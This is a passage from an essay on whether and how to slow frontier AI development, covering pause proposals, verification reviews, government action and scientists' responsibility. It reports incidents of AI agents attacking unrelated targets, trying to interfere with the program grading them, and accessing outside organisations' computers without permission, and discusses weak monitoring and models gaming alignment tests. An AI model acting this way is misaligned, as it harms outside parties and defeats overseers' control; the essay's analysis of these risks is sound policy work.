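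People feared losing control of such machines before the machines existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that a machine might act so fast that human criticism would come too late, so people had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. His argument is much weaker now, because developers train a model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines, which would design better ones still. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Joy's robot species was a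 later version of the same worry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. The letter may have helped bring about the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held that November, and the institutes that Britain and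 the United States set up to test models.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the letter came too early because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not carry out long tasks by themselves, as agents do, and were hardly capable of serious deception. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

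This is the Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view. Amodei is probably right about the experiments, but some preparations didn't need a dangerous model. Governments could have used those months to draft laws, design inspections and open talks with China, but in late 2026 all of these were still at an early stage.

In October 2025 the same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition with no fixed end date. Development of superintelligence would be banned until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, as well as Prince Harry and the American nationalist Steve Bannon. The main reason for a prohibition is that a mistake might be impossible to correct. People usually make technology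 safer by learning from accidents, but a system better than any human at planning, persuasion and programming might prevent them from switching it off after the first accident.

The statement applies to the finished product and leaves open which earlier steps people may take. Biologists faced the same problem with mirror life. The problem is worse for AI because no one can be sure beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, whereas a biologist would recognize a mirror ribosome.

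*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposed that governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, and also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment their developers keep them in. The paper would require developers to get a licence for training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors could check that limit fairly easily, since large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly.

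Both proposals put the burden of proof on developers, as strong precaution does. The condition in the October statement could be impossible to meet. If scientists can get convincing evidence that people can control a superintelligence only by studying a real one, they will never agree beforehand that people can control it. A supporter can answer that this is a reason not to build it, and the disagreement is then about how much people would lose by waiting.

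### Building a brake before using it

Many people inside the companies want something between a prohibition and business as usual. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about how much of the company's work AI had taken over. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of the new code in Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this trend was leading towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors, which is essentially what Good described.

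Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could keep up, according to the passage of its post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause, but the quoted passage is more cautious. Anthropic also promised to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need and to organise a debate about how verification might work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

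Employees across the industry made a similar request on 28 July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In early August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. If the laboratories would stop once they trusted their rivals to stop, the race is an assurance game, and verification could largely solve the problem.

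In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with regulatory supervisors. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government help because some agreements among competitors raise legal problems. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

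In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to support this. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a model's release or even its use inside the company. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

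Some critics don't believe the companies mean it. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who told Anthropic in June that "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company was promoting its coming share offering by discussing "an option they don't actually plan to take". Anthropic did later delay a training run, and announced the delay eleven days after the shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped to sell them. But, as Sacks noticed, it is odd for a company to keep building something it believes is gravely dangerous, and doing so relies on the argument that somebody worse would otherwise lead.

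The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the group proposed holding superintelligence back until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, work would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

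### The case for carrying on

The most serious argument for speed is that people will die because of delay. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei takes this argument seriously too. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he found that even a high chance of catastrophe was often worth accepting.

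Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives depends on how much the delay would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone. For a rough calculation, suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year, starting the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million more deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough, and counting future generations lowers the threshold much further.

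Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and agrees with Amodei that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce it, should therefore want the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should not, at least on the generous assumption, because no delay can reduce that risk by 0.75 percentage points. The two disagree about how likely disaster is and how much safety researchers would learn in a year, though they could agree completely about the value of a cure. Under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom himself favored moving quickly until such systems were nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Andreessen's.

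Improve the News Foundation summarises another objection to pausing, that people need practical experience with AI to defend themselves against its misuse. This is true, but it mainly supports studying existing models. Researchers were still finding new behaviour in those models months after training them.

Others fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but smaller rivals might worry that the leaders would keep that advantage. Shortly before the July statement, other companies had published a letter defending open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning such models, but it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which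 developers copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The risk that regulation will entrench the leading AI companies depends on the rule. A licence that costs millions would keep small companies out. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict only the leaders, since no one else can afford runs of that size, and would give other companies time to catch up.

Governments give the most weight to the argument about China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American slowdown longer than that could give the lead to China, whose government has made no commitments. Amodei considers that outcome worse than continuing, and wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips.

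But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment, and the American lead that could allow this is a year at most. Any further time would have to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far more than two, so he regards an international agreement as probably unavoidable. If safety needs more time than the American lead provides, negotiation with China should be the main task, although Amodei put it third.

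Such an agreement would have to do more than halt one kind of product. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades, published a draft in November 2025 that Lifland cites as one model. Under it, countries would cap the computing power used in training, keep AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict some research into better training methods. The research restrictions are the most troubling part for anyone who values free inquiry, because they would cover ideas that a few people could develop on paper. Without these restrictions, however, steady improvements in training methods could undo the cap.

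### Can developers show that they are in control?

Every position except outright prohibition relies on someone being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, has probably tried harder to do this than anyone else outside the AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that some of the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally might operate without their developers' permission.

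Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case for the safety of the company's own models on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of failure. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

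In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

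The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, their reason matters more than their verdict. A model that is safe because it is weak stops being safe when its developer makes it stronger, and every frontier company is trying to make its models stronger.

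METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to act, which it can't do if experts learn months later that a model might have passed it.

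Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training made a model trustworthy or merely taught it what the tests reward. This counts against any law that lets a company proceed after proving its model safe, because a regulator wouldn't yet know what to accept as proof.

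Containment has failed in several incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Amodei wrote that a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the program grading them. He worried that a similar but more capable group could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

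*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions when Anthropic's Claude models gained access to outside organisations' computers without permission. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, of about 141,000 records. It found no others as serious in a later search of about 481 million.

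These cases are strong evidence that containment can fail, because the people in charge were wrong about what the models could reach, much as the American laboratory staff in 2014 were wrong about which anthrax samples were dead. They are weaker evidence about the models' intentions than they may seem, since a model that believes it is in an exercise may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone.

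### What the companies have given up

Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, and was slowing work on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest such run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest models available to the public.

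On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

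Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate what this delay and the waiting periods Amodei had proposed would achieve. The figures below are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that most are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
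| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI takes over AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind, starting in January 2027 | AI takes over AI research about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments during the delay, and they will use the results when the big run starts. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, so a short wait adds up over several models. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thinks his group's estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low, but it would have to be ten times too low for the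 delay to gain even a month.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead over competitors while giving the rest of the world about two extra days. That is a poor trade, and it would discourage any company from delaying longer on its own. The delay was still useful if Anthropic used it to secure the model's files, since a thief who copied them could ignore every later safeguard.

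### What governments have done

The American government has more power over frontier AI than its official policy suggests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request.

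These events show that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the market, which it cannot do with a virus that has spread. But it may not use this power well. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Douglas holds that a restriction on research should be explicit and open to debate. By that standard, the framework is a bad rule even if its tests are good. Access before release also comes late for a danger that arises inside the company, where staff may have been using the model for months.

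On 29 September six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on the safety of superintelligence. It commits them to voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

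President Trump seems unlikely to introduce binding rules soon. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Some members of Congress disagree. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, backed the July statement and demanded mandatory rules in a press release (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

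International action has gone little further. During the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have done so. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but officials who have already exchanged accident reports may find it easier to believe each other about a slowdown.

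### How AI differs from dangerous biology

Useful AI capabilities are harder to separate from dangerous ones than mirror molecules are from mirror life. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software could also help someone attack the hospital. Developers may reduce misuse by training a model to refuse some requests and by filtering its answers. These measures do less to prevent loss of control, because customers pay for models that can pursue long tasks without supervision, and that same ability would make a misaligned system dangerous.

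*Keep the Future Human* favours narrower AI tools, which could provide some of the benefits. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is unlikely to escape human control. This would be a strong argument for trying such tools first if cures were the only reason to build superintelligence. But nobody knows how many cures need general intelligence, and companies also want systems that can do nearly any job.

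Commerce makes restraint more expensive than it was in 1974, when Berg and his colleagues gave up a few months of experiments in a field that had no products. If a frontier AI company stops, its customers can leave, its shareholders can sell and its idle data centres still cost money. Withholding public funds, the method of government restraint that works best in biology, would also have little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

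The most important difference from biology is that AI increasingly does the research on AI. In October, Infobae reported, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, up from the 80 percent given in the June post. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that only four years earlier, models could barely produce a coherent line. Self-regulation in biology worked partly because a small number of trained people had to do every experiment and could refuse. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people need to agree to a dangerous step, and those who do will have less time to recognize the danger.

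AI might also speed up the search for ways to control AI, and the companies are counting on this. Lifland calls their plans "nebulous" and does not expect them to succeed within a year or two. The hope is reasonable, but someone would have to check the safety research that a model produced, and METR's reviewers had trouble judging even a report that the company had prepared for readers.

Automated research is therefore the best place for an early limit, because it is the nearest thing in AI to self-replication. Each system would help to make a more capable one. During a waiting period, patients and other customers could still use existing models, and embedded evaluators could look at what a company's agents were doing. The limit would be hard to define, since companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, and they would argue about which new models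 had "significantly greater capabilities". A wait of 60 to 90 days would also use up much of a lead that may be only six months, unless Chinese developers waited too.

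## Who is responsible: scientists, companies or governments?

A limit on automated AI research would depend on engineers to report what their systems do, companies to hold back new models, and governments to enforce the delay. When several groups share a task, each can leave the worrying to the others. Scientists have often done so on principle, arguing that they only make discoveries and that society decides how to use them, an argument Sinsheimer called a cop-out.

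### Scientists discover, society decides

This view is still common in laboratories. One participant in the safety workshops studied in *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* described university biotechnologists who feel that thinking about such uncertainties "is not their job at all". Several academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* seemed to confuse taking responsibility for the later effects of their work with being legally liable for them, which would discourage them from accepting responsibility.

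After the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer said that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had "known sin". Percy Bridgman, a physicist who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard and won a Nobel Prize in 1946, told Time magazine, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." He thought that science needed complete freedom, and that making scientists answer for the consequences of their discoveries would destroy it.

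Bridgman's own conduct was more complicated. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) describes his work for the Manhattan Project, measuring how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure. The results helped in the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Jalloh defends him on the grounds that he saw science as an individual activity with its own standards, such as intellectual honesty. On this view, moral and political concerns are not among those standards, but a scientist is free to take them up as a citizen.

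In 1946 Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the coming bomb tests at Bikini Atoll. He worried that the argument against the ocean exploding might be weak. He said he was more concerned about the public's reaction than about the explosion itself, which would hardly matter to "a world of dead men". If people later learned that scientists had taken "a stupendous chance", they might turn against science and suppress it.

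Bridgman evidently expected somebody to check whether the test could kill everyone, and only physicists could make that check. It would make no difference to people living on the coast whether the physicists did so as scientists or as citizens.

### Recklessness and negligence

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, replies to Bridgman that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one that they should have noticed but didn't. Someone who burns the brush off a dry field is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they know it may spread and light it anyway. Either way, they are to blame if the neighbour's farm burns down, even though they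 never intended it.

Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer does not have to report a client's past crimes, because other people in the legal system have the job of uncovering them. Douglas argues that science has no such arrangement. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe calculated that it could not. Outsiders did not know about the project, and few could have done the calculation.

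An outside body could completely take over the duty to think about the consequences of research only if it followed the work at every stage and had the power to change the scientists' decisions. That would leave scientists with almost no independence. Douglas concludes that scientists who want to keep their independence have to think about the consequences themselves.

She does not expect scientists to foresee everything. The legal test for negligence is what a reasonable person would have considered, and she thinks it may be easier to apply to scientists than to other people, because they constantly discuss the implications of their work. But the test can also be harder to apply to them, as mirror life suggests. The synthetic biologists who recommended work on mirror bacteria probably took as much care as their field expected, but their project lacked immunologists. When an organism might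 be impossible to recall, it seems reasonable to expect its makers to ask experts in other fields what it could do.

### When the harm depends on someone else

Most dangerous knowledge does harm only if somebody later misuses it, but the philosopher David Koepsell argued in *On Genies and Bottles* (2010) that scientists still have a duty of restraint. He drew this duty from biomedical ethics, which requires researchers to respect the people they experiment on, avoid harming them and distribute the burdens fairly. Koepsell extended these principles from the volunteers in a study to humanity as a whole. He thought scientists should weigh possible catastrophes before they pursue or publish a result, and one of his examples was the vaccine-resistant mousepox virus.

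Responsibility is harder to extend to research that causes harm only through other people's actions. A doctor who injects a volunteer with something harmful causes the injury directly. The mousepox paper could lead to an epidemic only if other people adapted the method to a human virus, grew the virus and released it. Those people would deserve most of the blame, but others who had helped them could still share some of it.

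Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, compares scientists with arms manufacturers. Hardly anyone thinks a company may sell weapons without considering who will use them, even though the company doesn't fire them. People can also use knowledge well or badly, so he thinks scientists should sometimes assess its likely uses.

The extent of the duty depends on how much more a wrongdoer would need to cause harm. The biologists who discovered DNA-cutting enzymes did nothing wrong, even if a weapons programme later used them, because the enzymes had countless other uses and nobody could have predicted the misuse. If someone publishes complete instructions for making a lethal human virus, a reader needs little more than the equipment and the intention to use them. The mousepox team fell between these cases because they learned of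 the danger only after the experiment but before they published.

Official statements of the duty can be weak. In 2005 science academies from more than 60 countries endorsed a statement that scientists should refuse to do research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind", according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Almost no research fits that description, since even the H5N1 experiments might have had some benefit. But in the same statement the academies asked scientists to always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, which is much closer to Heather Douglas's standard.

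There is a case for scientists leaving the judgement to others. In the 1530s the Italian mathematician Tartaglia worked out how the angle of a cannon affects where the ball lands, then burned his papers because he thought it wrong to improve the art of killing. *The past and future of RRI*, an article on responsible innovation, says he published the theory a few years later, when Turkish armies were threatening Vienna and northern Italy. He had changed his mind about who ought to have better cannon, and a mathematician has no special ability to judge that.

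Thomas Douglas thinks the best argument for letting scientists ignore the uses of their work is that specialists in security and ethics could assess whole classes of research, probably better and more efficiently than thousands of scientists working separately. But this excuses scientists only if the specialists exist and do their job, and in 2014 he found that ethics committees generally looked at how researchers treated their subjects, not at how others might misuse the results. Even with good specialists, he would want scientists to at least briefly consider the uses of their work when the risk was clear and severe, because this would take very little time and might prevent a disaster. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow was more critical of the whole idea, and in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* he called such "comfortable categories" a moral trap.

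### Many hands

Bethe could do his calculation alone, but large projects divide the work among so many people that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on government officials.

Sometimes each person on a project knows only part of what is needed to see a danger. For example, one engineer sets up a test for an AI model, another writes its instructions and a third reads the logs, and nobody notices that the test is connected to the internet. At other times, everyone sees the danger but nobody has the power to stop the work. A laboratory can reduce both problems by naming in advance one person who can halt a project and to whom anyone can report. This does not settle what everyone else is responsible for.

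The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed in 1975 why a small share in a harm is a poor excuse. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one villager's lunch, every bandit has clearly done wrong. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have made no real difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry.

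Thomas Douglas makes a similar point about research. A scientist whose own paper hardly increases the risk of a dangerous virus may still belong to a group whose papers together increase it a great deal. Douglas argues that this is a reason not to join the group.

### Would a replacement do the same work?

Governments say that a rival country will go ahead if they stop, and scientists say that someone else will take the job if they refuse it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a post in a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they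 do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent.

George's excuse that someone else would do the work is better than most, because he knows who would replace him. Scientists usually have to guess, and Thomas Douglas doubts that they make as little difference as they say. Any of the H5N1 researchers could have broken their voluntary moratorium, but they kept it for a year. Small delays can also add up when later discoveries build on earlier ones.

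The replacement argument also weakens the case for taking a dangerous job to make it safer. If the next applicant would do the harmful work just as well, perhaps they would do the safety work just as well too. Someone who uses the argument to play down the harm they do can't ignore it when counting the good.

Oppenheimer gave a different excuse at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. Explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb once other physicists had found a good design, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb. Scientists may well behave this way, but they should not do so when the results are irreversible, because the argument then begins after the best chance to stop has passed.

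The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate, he recalled in a passage quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005). He never imagined that the Allies should use theirs. He was unhappy in the work but kept going in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, so he resigned and went back to England. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

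*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the scientists' peace organisation, says that Rotblat was accused of spying when he left, that his belongings vanished on the train journey, and that he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was going. His departure therefore had little chance of persuading anybody else, and there is no sign that it delayed the bomb. But he had stopped taking part in work he no longer thought justified, which was the only thing fully in his power. He went on to campaign against nuclear weapons for decades, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

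### What companies can decide

Companies set the pace of research, own the results, and decide what outsiders may see. After Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers, US Representative Casar asked the company for the logs. His second letter complained that it had not released them or said how often its internal models had acted outside their containers during the past year (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). A scientist who wanted to warn the public would need much the same information, which belongs to the employer.

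Companies, including the start-ups that hope to edit embryos, also answer to investors. But the leading AI companies have a weak excuse if they say shareholders leave them no choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. Directors of such a company have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people affected by its conduct. This duty is hard to enforce, however, because Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over it, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

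In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Anthropic took a different approach the next day, proposing that developers prepare a way to pause together. OpenAI is right about who should make rules for everyone. Nobody elected it, and a company writing rules for its rivals would be tempted to favour itself.

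But the statement does not settle what a company should do before there are any rules. A company that can stop a dangerous project doesn't need to wait for a law. OpenAI showed this in August when it slowed work on Astra, but it was also free to speed up again. Ten days after publishing its account of the slowdown, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

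A company can reply that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will take the lead. That is a serious argument against abandoning the field, but a weak one against precautions such as checking that a test is sealed off from the internet or telling the public how often such seals have failed. These precautions may delay a company by days or embarrass it, but they rarely cause it to lose the lead.

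A company that wants governments to decide should be willing to let them do so. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. The governor vetoed the bill, and two years later there was still no comparable federal law.

### Why governments are not neutral

Only a government can make every laboratory in a country stop, and in a democracy voters can remove the government. This gives it a better claim to decide than any company or scientist. But governments also pay for dangerous research and compete with each other to finish it. The American government funded the atomic bomb, the H5N1 experiments and the early work on mirror cells.

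Governments can also keep research secret from the people it endangers. Wartime secrecy stopped Rotblat from explaining why he left the Manhattan Project, and it prevented any public debate about the bomb before Hiroshima. Governments had good reason to keep the designs from Germany, but the same rules also hid that the project's original purpose no longer applied.

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) recalls that the plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the race. The terms also made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had its bombs.

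Even a government that serves its own voters well doesn't answer to people in other countries, but an escaped virus would infect them too. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that scientists used an October 2026 letter to ask for an international regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public. The regulator might take years to negotiate, but a single country could almost immediately require companies to disclose breaches.

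*The Idea of Precaution*, a discussion of rules for biotechnology, says researchers should warn the authorities early when they see a possible danger. Governments, in turn, must receive these warnings and act on them quickly, because warnings do little good if officials can ignore them.

### Leave or stay?

By late 2026 some AI researchers had decided that neither their employers nor their governments were doing enough. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. He wrote in a statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), that neither company was acting responsibly. He accepted that Anthropic's staff understood the danger, but said they believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether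 they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error in its day-to-day work, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and he wanted the industry to copy the layers of safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

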